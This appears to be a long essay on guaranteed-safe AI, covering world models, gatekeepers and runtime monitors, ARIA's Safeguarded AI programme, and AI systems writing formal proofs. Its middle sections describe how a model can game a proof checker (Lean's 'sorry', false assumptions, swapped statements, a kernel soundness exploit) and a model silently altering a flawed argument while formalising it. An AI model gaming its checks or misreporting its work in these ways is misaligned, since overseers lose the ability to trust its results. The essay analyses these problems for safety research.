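| Verifier | 8 | A search with a known coverage after a limited time | Probability, mathematical proof |
| Verifier | 9 | A proved limit on the probability of failure | Formal verification |
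| Verifier | 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to follow | Formal verification, clear mathematical writing |

A developer can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling a machine's sensors rigorously and the people around it loosely. But Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. Level 9 may be enough where there is a formal proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof without people having to understand it. No comparable program can check whether a world model is true.

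The supply of specialists may matter less if developers can reuse their work. Developers could use a good model of a power grid for every AI system that later helps to run that grid. Dalrymple and colleagues expect each new guarantee to take less work because of this reuse, whereas developers have to repeat thorough tests for every new system.

### A controller for a chemical tank

Suppose an AI system runs a tank that overflows above 100 litres. Once a minute, it reads the level and decides whether the inlet valve should be open. In the world model, an open valve lets in at most 5 litres a minute, a closed valve lets in nothing, and the outlet removes between 0 and 3 litres a minute. The forbidden states are those with more than 100 litres in the tank. A small program called a gatekeeper sits between the AI system and the valve, and closes the valve whenever the reading is above 90 litres.

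We can prove that a tank that starts with at most 95 litres never overflows. Suppose a minute begins with at most 95 litres. If the reading is 90 or less, the valve may be open, and the level can reach at most 95 by the end of the minute. If the reading is above 90, the valve is closed and the level cannot rise. Either way, the next minute also begins with at most 95 litres, so the same reasoning applies to every later minute. The proof works for an AI system of any size because it does not depend on how the system makes its decisions.

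Now suppose the model omits the fact that the valve takes three minutes to close and can let in 5 litres a minute while it does. The level is 90 litres, nothing is flowing out, and the AI system opens the valve. A minute later the tank holds 95 litres and the gatekeeper orders the valve to close. Another 15 litres flow in, which would bring the total to 110, so the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but only for a valve that closes at once.

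Once the model includes the delay, a limit of 80 litres is low enough, because four minutes of inflow bring the level to exactly 100. Finding the omission takes knowledge of valves, and skill at proof does not help. The repaired proof also assumes that the sensor works. If the sensor sticks at 70 litres, the gatekeeper will let the AI system keep the valve open until the tank overflows.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that allows for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one-minute steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. The formula is less useful for the slow valve, because a model that omits the delay is wrong from the start. An engineer who had forgotten the delay would also have chosen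 too small an ε.

### Facts, exceptions and the effects of actions

Knowledge representation can make such omissions less likely. An ontology of the plant's equipment might record that every valve of a certain type takes three minutes to close, and that the tank's inlet valve is of that type. A program could then derive the delay and add it to the model, even if the engineer building the model had not thought of it.

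Exceptions are harder. A closed valve lets nothing in unless it leaks, grit is holding it open, or a maintenance worker has connected a bypass pipe. The list has no obvious end, and specialists still struggle with rules that hold only normally, such as the rule that birds fly, as Delgrande and colleagues conceded. If the modeller ignores an exception, the guarantee doesn't cover it, but if the modeller allows for a leak of unlimited size, nobody can prove that the tank won't overflow.

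A modeller also has to specify what each action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, known as the frame problem, in 1969. Suppose a model of a plant includes the statement that opening valve A makes valve A open. In ordinary logic, that statement does not determine whether valve B is still closed or the next tank is still full. The modeller could add a statement for each fact that each action leaves unchanged, but a plant with 50 actions and 200 facts might need nearly 10,000 such statements.

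In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution that needs only one statement for each fact. For example, valve B is open after an action if the action opened it, or if it was already open and the action did not close it. The plant then needs 200 statements. But the modeller must list everything that can change each fact. If workers can open valve B by hand and the list leaves this out, the program will wrongly conclude that the valve is still closed.

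Safety proofs often need the more cautious assumption that anything uncertain may change. The model of the tank, for example, allows the outflow to take any value from 0 to 3 litres a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing the same for people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict. The model would give a set of things a person might do, and the proof would have to cover them all. Much of the modeller's skill is in choosing what to hold fixed, because nothing can be proved if everything may vary and any valve might open by itself.

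### Whether language models can supply the knowledge

Collecting knowledge by hand was one of the things that held back expert systems, and language models have absorbed much of what people have written down. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using language models to write world models as probabilistic programs, which people can read and which represent uncertainty explicitly. They expect the main difficulty to be making the predictions accurate. They put this approach at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. AI systems could also criticise a draft specification or look for cases where two drafts conflict.

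Translating written rules into logic is a narrower task, and companies already sell it. In August 2025, Amazon's cloud business released a service that turns a company's policy into logical rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them. Amazon advertised an accuracy of up to 99%. That is high for a single answer, but in a large model the chance of an error grows with the number of rules. If a translator gets each rule right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting 100 rules all right.

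Errors that make a specification too weak are the hardest to notice, because the proof still succeeds. Developers tend to notice that a specification is too strong when no program can meet it.

Language models also cannot have read facts that nobody wrote down, such as that one particular valve tends to stick in cold weather. SAILS, a British government-funded project on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people who work in the industry before building its mathematical models, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The builders of expert systems did something similar in the 1980s. AI can now do much of the writing, but somebody still has to ask the right questions and recognise a wrong answer.

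### Objections to the world model

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers two critiques the most substantive, one by Andrew Dickson and one by Zac Hatfield-Dodds in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dickson mainly objects that any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He adds that predictions also need detailed data about the starting conditions, which is often unavailable.

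Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45, and it may not need precise data about the starting conditions. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot. The range for the tank's outflow is a simple example.

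In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to think that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another commenter asks how anyone could build one of human psychology. This is a serious problem for systems that talk to people. If the model allows people to respond to advice in any way, almost any advice could lead to harm, and the proof fails. If it rules out some responses, someone has to know that people never respond in those ways.

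Ammann also relies on defences outside the model. A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens, and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but thinks monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on a model gives people a good reason to keep checking the model. In the tank example, a monitor would notice the level rising after an order to close the valve. Engineers could correct the model in time if this first happened at 50 litres, but at 95 the tank would still overflow unless it had an emergency drain.

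It is easier to guarantee that a system is safe for a short period than for a long one. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to prove that for the next couple of steps, a cautious backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. This works well for machines with a safe state to return to, but less well for an AI system that writes software or gives advice, because the harm may come months later and nobody can take the advice back.

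Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that the AI systems people most fear losing control of could reliably carry out complicated plans, so accurate models of the world must be possible by the time such systems exist. But an AI system may hold its knowledge in a form that people cannot audit. A safety proof must also cover every way disaster could happen, which takes more than finding one plan that works.

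They also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes the assumptions explicit. This is an advantage, since an engineer could find the missing valve delay by reading the model of the tank. But people may still be unable to write down enough of the assumptions for a more complicated system.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a safety proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physical theories are accurate enough in ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Ordinary omissions such as the slow valve seem a much greater danger than new physics.

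### Objections to the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because the effect of advice depends on facts about the person who follows it. Specifying instead that it never gives advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about whether some outcomes are harmful.

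A measurable substitute for harm can fail once an AI system optimises for it. For example, an AI system in a hospital that had to keep recorded complications low could discourage staff from recording them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. More capable systems need more accurate specifications.

One way to handle components that are hard to specify formally is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can state that a car must not hit one. This approach suits physical systems, where many harms are visible events such as collisions. It helps less with deception or manipulation, which have no such visible sign.

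Another reply is to replace the hard question with an easier one. The 2024 paper proposes machines that provably refuse to make dangerous DNA sequences. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that proving a sequence harmless would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answered, in a comment on Ammann's post, that nobody had to prove this. A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. However, the 2024 paper describes an AI system that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a limit, so the objection was based on a fair reading. Omohundro's version is far more feasible, but safety would depend mostly on the board's judgement, and scientists would have to wait for approval of every new sequence.

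Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal account of what the system should optimise, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is only partly true, because training a model on principles in ordinary language requires a score to optimise but doesn't require anyone to define honesty in logic first. Such training gives no guarantee, but it can improve a model's behaviour where no one can write the specification that a guarantee would require.

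### From software to physical outcomes

Formal verification helped show that the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, was free of certain errors. Dickson stresses that this proof did not cover the landing, since a short circuit or a faulty transistor could still have ended the mission. He also accuses supporters of guaranteed safe AI of mostly promising zero failure rates for systems in the physical world.

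Martinez Suñe, a verification researcher, replied that the 2024 paper does not depend on a zero failure rate, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. He is right about that paper, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal better. A proved limit on a probability also depends on the model used in the proof. If the model of the tank leaves out the valve's delay, a proof that the risk of an overflow is below 1% is no more reliable than a proof that it is zero.

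Tegmark and Omohundro concede that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their hardware. They propose verifying the hardware too, and building it so that any tampering is obvious. Someone would then have to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Ammann now lists a version of this among the open problems. People who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are dealing with.

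Verified software can still make physical systems safer. The verified components from DARPA's HACMS programme withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter. That result concerned break-ins, which software can prevent, and did not show that the helicopter would never crash.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Hatfield-Dodds calls guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024, set out to provide one. Dalrymple designed and directed the programme, which aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as power grids, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

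Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that ARIA published in May 2026, that this aim changed because AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

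| Part | Purpose | Teams and money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Languages for world models, specifications and proofs | At least 18 projects | At least 11 active |
| Platform and human–AI interaction | Software for storing, checking and auditing formal work | £14.2 million planned for three to six teams | Funded |
| Social integration | Deciding whose preferences a specification reflects, and who oversees its use | Six teams | Funded |
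| Machine learning | Specialised AI systems that use the tools | £18 million planned | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Physical applications | Guarantees for systems such as supply chains | Nine teams in the first phase | Second phase cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | Proofs about widely used software and hardware | Eight projects, £22 million | Under way |

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the theory teams, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the platform's budget, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number of teams in the first phase of applications.

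The theory projects suggest that money can still attract people with formal skills. Their leaders include specialists in logic, probability and category theory, a branch of mathematics used to describe how large systems are built from smaller ones. Most of them work at universities in Britain or elsewhere in Europe. The list does not show whether these researchers are new to AI safety or gave up other verification work.

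The cybersecurity projects aim to produce proofs for software and hardware that many people rely on, including systems for containing AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes eight-week sprints, which let teams set more ambitious goals as AI improves. Security software is a sensible place to start, because its behaviour is easier to model than a chemical plant's and attackers will quickly test the result. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable but does not regard it as an AI safety agenda in itself.

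Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to end in December 2027, which leaves little time to test its methods on physical systems. The remaining teams in the first phase may produce some evidence, but ARIA no longer plans the larger demonstration that would have been the most direct answer to Dickson.

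The revised plan also changes which skills the programme needs most. Ammann expects AI agents to produce most of the proofs, while a small human team audits the specifications and assumptions behind them. Part of the budget therefore goes to tools that show auditors unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If the tools work, a few good auditors could supervise a large amount of verification. They would need to know enough about both logic and the plant to question details such as how long a valve takes to close.

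## AI systems that write proofs

Language models can now write formal proofs, so deep learning supplies some of the expertise that critics say it displaces. If models can do the work of verification specialists, AI safety needs fewer of them. How many fewer depends on how much of the specialists' work consists of writing proofs.

### What proof used to cost

The seL4 kernel, which controls a computer's memory and keeps its programs apart, is a well-documented example of proof by hand. By 2009, its proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including general tools and libraries that the earlier figure of 165,000 lines excludes. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700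 lines of C and left out the code that starts the kernel.

Much of the work went into invariants, which are facts that stay true however the kernel runs. One is that every reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the right type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, most of which were interrelated.

The specification took only four person-months, a sixtieth of the time spent on the proof, but the developers learned what it should contain partly by trying to prove things about it. During the first stage of the proof, they made about 300 changes to the specification and 200 to a more detailed design, and about half of these changes fixed mistakes in the algorithms or the design. Automating the proof could save almost all of the work, but the machine would have to report such mistakes, or someone would have to find them in another way.

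Kleppmann calculates that the proof took half a person-day for every line of code, and guesses that perhaps a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. His guess covers only the hardest kind of formal work, and tens of thousands of engineers may be able to use some formal method. He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and that users bear much of the cost of the bugs.

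### How a model and a checker work together

A model finds a proof by trial and error. It receives a formal statement and proposes a proof, or just the next step. The proof assistant either accepts the proposal or returns an error, usually with the part of the argument that is still missing. The model revises its attempt and resubmits it until the proof passes or the attempts run out.

In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude Opus 5.5 proved that a program correctly reverses the digits of a number. The program repeatedly moves the last digit of one number to the end of another. Starting from 123 and 0, it reaches 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. To prove the program correct for every input, the model has to find an invariant of this loop.

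Suppose the model first proposes that neither number is ever negative. This is true, and every pass through the loop preserves it, but it does not imply that the final answer is 321, so the proof assistant would report that the conclusion is still unproved. A stronger invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair of numbers would give the right answer. This holds at the start, every pass preserves it, and once there are no digits left to move, it implies that the second number is the answer. Opus 5.5 found this invariant, and its complete proof passed on the third official check, after about two minutes.

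An unreliable model can still be useful if it can make many attempts and a proof checker tests each one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 40 attempts have a 98.5% chance of producing at least one valid proof. Without a checker, a person might have to read all 40 to find it.

The checker's verdict can also guide search and training. A search program can try several next steps from the same point and abandon the ones that fail. In reinforcement learning, an accepted proof earns a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar proofs more likely. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies this method to verified programs. No person has to grade the proofs, so the model can train on as many statements as its developers can supply.

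Lean breaks every proof down into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. One rule derives B from A and "if A, then B". A sound kernel accepts only steps that lead from true statements to true statements. If the axioms are true, the last line of an accepted proof is therefore also true, whether the model reasoned well, guessed or tried to deceive its users. De Moura, who created Lean, points out that users can also export proofs and check them with a separate program.

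A model can still try to get round the checker. Lean's "sorry" command marks a gap in a proof, and Dafny lets a programmer assume something false, from which anything can be proved. A model could also replace the statement to be proved with a trivial one. Bursuc and colleagues wrote software to detect such tricks. Serbanuta and colleagues required the statement to match the original exactly and allowed no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

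### Results in mathematics

Until recently, large formal proofs in mathematics needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. But OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow called the hypothesis "toast" in the blog's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), although he had not verified the proof himself.

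A formal proof lets experts accept a result before they have understood the argument, but someone still has to read the theorem's statement. Szeider did this within a day in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, for a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is still true, but a proof checker does not assess whether a result is useful.

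Experts also had to make the proof understandable. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler versions within days, and OpenAI arranged for three leading complexity theorists to study the original.

Estimates of what AI cannot formalise have gone out of date quickly. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow explained why results about classes of problems are hard to put into Lean. Papers often omit steps that are obvious to a reader, such as the fact that a computer can quickly compare two strings of bits. Proving this for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, takes a lot of tedious detail. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of one such result, that randomness does not let programs with very little memory solve more problems. Fortnow added an update suggesting that readers might "ignore this whole post".

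### When the formal proof differs from the paper

A Lean proof of a theorem does not show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have believed the original argument was sound.

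Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four more derivatives than appear in the result, while the closest Lean version needs five. The Lean theorem is still correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. But the Lean code does not prove the paper's stronger estimate, which other mathematicians may want to reuse.

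They also argue that faithful translation is harder in general than any problem a computer can solve, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous. This is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so we can't infer from it how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

The theorem that Lean checks can also differ from the one people had in mind. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) identifies this, rather than faults in Lean, as the main concern about formally verified results. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence used AI to translate into Lean a ChatGPT-generated paper that gave a counterexample to a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a Lean specialist describes reading the formal version with a colleague to see exactly what it proved. They confirmed that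 Lean had checked only a conditional statement, that the counterexample exists if a certain deep theorem of number theory holds.

Reading a statement takes much less time than reading a proof, but the reader must still know both the mathematics and the formal language. In mathematics, the statement is often short and uses definitions that many people have already examined, but a program's specification may be new and thousands of lines long.

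### Verified programs

Researchers use benchmarks of small programs to measure progress in proving software correct. Some tasks require a proof for an existing program, while others require both the program and the proof. Verus checks programs written in the language Rust.

| Benchmark | Task | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Complete proofs of existing programs in Dafny | 782 programs | 68% in June 2024, 89% in 2025 |
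| Vericoding benchmark | Write program and proof in Dafny | 2,334 specifications | 82% in 2025 |
| Vericoding benchmark | Write program and proof in Verus | 2,166 specifications | 44% in 2025 |
| Vericoding benchmark | Write program and proof in Lean | 2,361 specifications | 27% in 2025 |
| VeriContest | Prove existing programs correct in Verus | 946 problems | 14% at the first attempt in May 2026 |
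| VeriContest, restated | Prove the same kind of programs correct in Lean | 1,007 problems | 100% with repeated attempts in October 2026 |

The DafnyBench scores are for the best single model. The scores for Bursuc and colleagues' vericoding benchmark count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 68% of its Dafny tasks and 18% of its Lean tasks.

The last row covers work by Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, a company that sells verification. They translated VeriContest's specifications and programs into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and 71% passed at the first official check.

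The jump from 14% to 100% is partly due to different test conditions. GPT-5.5, which scored 14%, had one attempt at each problem, while Opus 5.5 could submit up to 40 attempts and run Lean freely between them. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest published Verus proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. Opus 5.5 may have seen those published proofs in training, but nobody had previously written Lean proofs of the 1,325 theorems.

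Newer models have also made this work cheap. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, proved none of the theorems it tried from a sample of ten. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest. The cheapest of those successful settings cost about 50 cents per theorem.

These programs solve programming puzzles and are much smaller than an operating-system kernel. They are also independent, so changing one cannot invalidate a proof about another. AI has started to verify larger and more practical software too, such as the 123 open-source libraries mentioned earlier. In early 2026 an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new code correct. Someone later found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that such programs need to run. The proof had relied on the runtime being correct, much as a proof about source code relies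 on the compiler being correct.

A verified program can also fail in ways that its specification does not cover. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified its solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. Only six of those solutions passed the competition's own tests. Forty-four ran out of time and two ran out of memory, because the specifications set no limits on either.

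### Weak and empty specifications

The success rates above do not show whether the specifications were good. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof is tied to a stated requirement, and whether that requirement expresses what the user wanted. A single verification score can obscure these differences.

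A program might be meant to return the largest number in a list. If its author writes no postcondition, Dafny still checks that the program stops and never reads past the end of the list, but not that it returns the right number. If the postcondition says only that the result is at least 0, a program that always returns 0 passes, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that uses Dafny as an intermediate step in writing Python programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's 1,640 attempts at a set of simple programming tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately written specification. On a harder set of tasks, 89% had no postcondition.

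The system had largely followed its instructions, since the example in its prompt had no postcondition either. Some of the programs may also have worked. But reading "99.1% verified" as "99.1% proved correct" would have been a serious mistake.

A stricter system, which had to write a specification and tie every proof to it, did better, but 11% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 15% on another. Vempaty and colleagues treat these failures as a rough measure of how often the specifications were wrong, because faulty tests or tools could also cause some of them.

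The vericoding benchmark has comparable problems. Besides the 9% of specifications that were too weak, Bursuc and colleagues judged another 15% to be poor translations from another language. Both figures come from a small sample of successful tasks. Weak specifications are probably more common in that sample than in the whole benchmark, because they are easier to satisfy.

Better models and more careful methods can reduce these errors. Serbanuta and colleagues used software and Opus 5.5 to restate all 1,007 VeriContest specifications, and found none that had become wrong or weaker as a result. They checked 658 by running them on correct and deliberately altered examples. For the other 349 they relied mainly on review by an AI agent, and for many of these the agent reviewed only a sample. The restatements also started from specifications written by experts. When GPT-5.5 wrote VeriContest specifications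 from plain descriptions, it got 48% right at the first attempt.

### Keeping the checker sound

In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda both accepted an invalid proof, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026). The proof, from a public repository, was an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple rule for halving or tripling whole numbers always leads to 1. The case counts against Kleppmann's argument that a small, verified proof checker makes it "virtually impossible" for an invalid proof to pass.

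The proof exploited a fault in how the kernel handled certain definitions. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the fault allowed a malicious program to prove any theorem, including a contradiction. Nanoda did not have this fault, but it had a different one that the same proof could exploit. An independent checker therefore gives less protection against a deliberate attack than against an accidental error, because the attacker can look for weaknesses in both the kernel and the checker.

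Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a short example of the problem, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. De Moura expects more such cases because AI systems are good at finding these faults. The developers also used AI to attack the kernel themselves and found three more faults, which they fixed in a later release in September.

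Training could make the problem worse, because a model could learn to exploit a fault in the checker, like the loopholes in the training tasks described earlier. A model that learned to prove contradictions would get a perfect score on every task. Catching this takes only a few people who understand the kernel's logic well enough to recognise an impossible result and trace its cause, but everyone who relies on the proofs depends on them.

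### Whether specification becomes the scarce skill

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He expected proofs to become easy to produce, and people to want them for AI-written code that nobody had time to review. He thought the main obstacle would be cultural, because engineers would take time to realise that the methods had become practical. The VeriContest results support his prediction that proofs would become easy to produce, at least for small programs, but they do not show that ordinary companies have started to use the methods.

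Kleppmann also expects specification to become the difficult part, though he considers it much easier than writing proofs by hand. Congdon (2025) responded to him in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, which emphasizes specification more. Both could be right, because specification can be easier than proof by hand and still become the bottleneck once AI makes proof nearly effortless.

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years. If AI wrote the proofs and specialists wrote only the specifications, at four person-months each, the same labour would cover 60 kernels. Fewer specialists would then be needed unless demand for verified systems rose more than 60-fold. But the four-month figure leaves out what the team learned from doing the proof. If a sound specification takes two person-years, the same labour would cover only ten kernels, and a tenfold rise in demand would require as many specialists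 as before.

Models may also learn to write good specifications, but training them to do so is harder because no checker can determine whether a specification is good. Tests can partly substitute for one. VeriContest checks whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects altered ones. This works for puzzles with known answers, but much less well for the behaviour of an AI system, or for a new system whose users have not decided how it should behave in unusual cases.

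The little evidence on how well models judge AI safety research is discouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human and 50% for random guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to 50% and one scored below it. Judging proposals is a different task from writing specifications, and 92 pairs is a small sample. But both tasks require judging what matters, which no checker can do, and the newer models did poorly on this test despite being strong at proof.

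Deep learning has therefore replaced much of the labour of proof, but it relied on the fields it is said to have displaced. People trained in formal methods built Lean, Dafny and Verus and wrote many of the examples that models learned from. Bursuc and colleagues think models scored lower with Verus than with Dafny partly because Verus is newer and models have been trained on less of it. Models that can train against a proof checker will depend less on such examples, but people will still have to decide what each new system should guarantee and notice when a proof guarantees something else.

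## Whether the expertise can be rebuilt, and whether to keep it in reserve

The fourth premise is that the skills are slow to rebuild. How slow depends on how long it takes to train a specialist, what the training costs and how many specialists are left to teach. The number left can matter more than the speed of training. Suppose every specialist, including new ones, can train two newcomers every three years (an invented figure). A field with 100 specialists would have 300 after three years. A field with ten would have 30, and would need nine years to reach 270. A field with none would have to start from books and old code.

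If the estimates by Kleppmann and Petre are right, a few hundred people can still write proofs as hard as seL4's, and perhaps tens of thousands have some competence in formal methods. The practical questions are whether these groups could grow quickly if demand rose, and whether they could shrink so much before then that important skills disappeared.

### Skills that nobody has written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but cannot explain how they do it. Newcomers usually learn such tacit knowledge by working alongside someone who already has it.

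In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and contact with someone who knew only the theory was not enough. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with people who had a working laser. Even the builders did not fully understand what they were passing on. For example, one wire had to be short, which meant mounting a heavy component upside down, and people who copied a working laser closely could get this right without knowing that it mattered.

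Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing American weapons designers. They argued that if everyone stopped designing the weapons and the last designers retired, a later government would have to reinvent much of the craft, though they did not claim this would be impossible. Part of their evidence was how long other countries took to copy the first bombs. Los Alamos had needed a little over two years to build them. The Soviet Union took about four years despite having detailed information from spies, and Britain took about five although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Shortages of plutonium and money also slowed both countries, so the need to relearn the craft explains only part of the delay.

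### How much of proof engineering is tacit

Proof engineering, the work of building and maintaining large formal proofs, should be easier to recover than laser building. The seL4 proofs are public, the tools are free and a computer checks every step. Collins's scientists could see that a laser had failed but often couldn't tell why. A proof assistant's error messages are more informative, so a beginner can practise alone.

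Checking an old proof therefore takes almost no tacit knowledge. Extending one takes more, because the engineer has to choose useful invariants and arrange the proof so that a small change to the program does not break hundreds of lemmas. Someone also has to keep the tools working.

Tools that calculate seL4's worst-case execution time, the longest that an operation of the kernel can take, illustrate the last problem. Engineers need to know this time for machines that must react in time, such as a car's brakes. The tools were public, but when Chen, an outsider, tried to use them in 2021, he needed help from the people who knew them. He asked in *Graph-refine Toolset Usability Issues (for WCET analysis)* whether one program was broken, how to write a file that another step required, and whether repeating a 2016 experiment required the proofs from that time.

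The analysis had fallen out of use years before. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) date the original work to fifteen years earlier, when it was the first of its kind for a kernel that protects programs from one another. In *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis*, Sillitoe (2026) says the analysis became unusable in about 2017. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* gives several reasons: the chip designer Arm stopped publishing how long its newer processors take to carry out each instruction, the program underneath the tools had no maintainer, and the kernel became more complicated.

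By 2026 the group had the analysis running again, on the open processor design RISC-V. But it still used placeholder figures for how long each instruction takes and how often each loop can repeat, so it could not yet guarantee anything about timing. Little of the loss was tacit knowledge. It came mostly from changes to the chips and the kernel while the tools were not updated, and any skill that exists only in an archive can become outdated in the same way.

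AI systems can read old code and proofs and may work out some of what the original engineers never explained. They have less material in knowledge representation, because the old expert systems record the rules their builders settled on but seldom the interview questions that produced them. Most of those builders are retired or close to retirement.

### How neural network research survived

Neural networks themselves fell out of favour twice. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple networks. For example, a network with one layer of adjustable weights cannot tell whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. Minsky and Papert doubted that extra layers would help much but had not proved it. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, argued in 1996 that researchers nevertheless came to treat the matter as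 closed.

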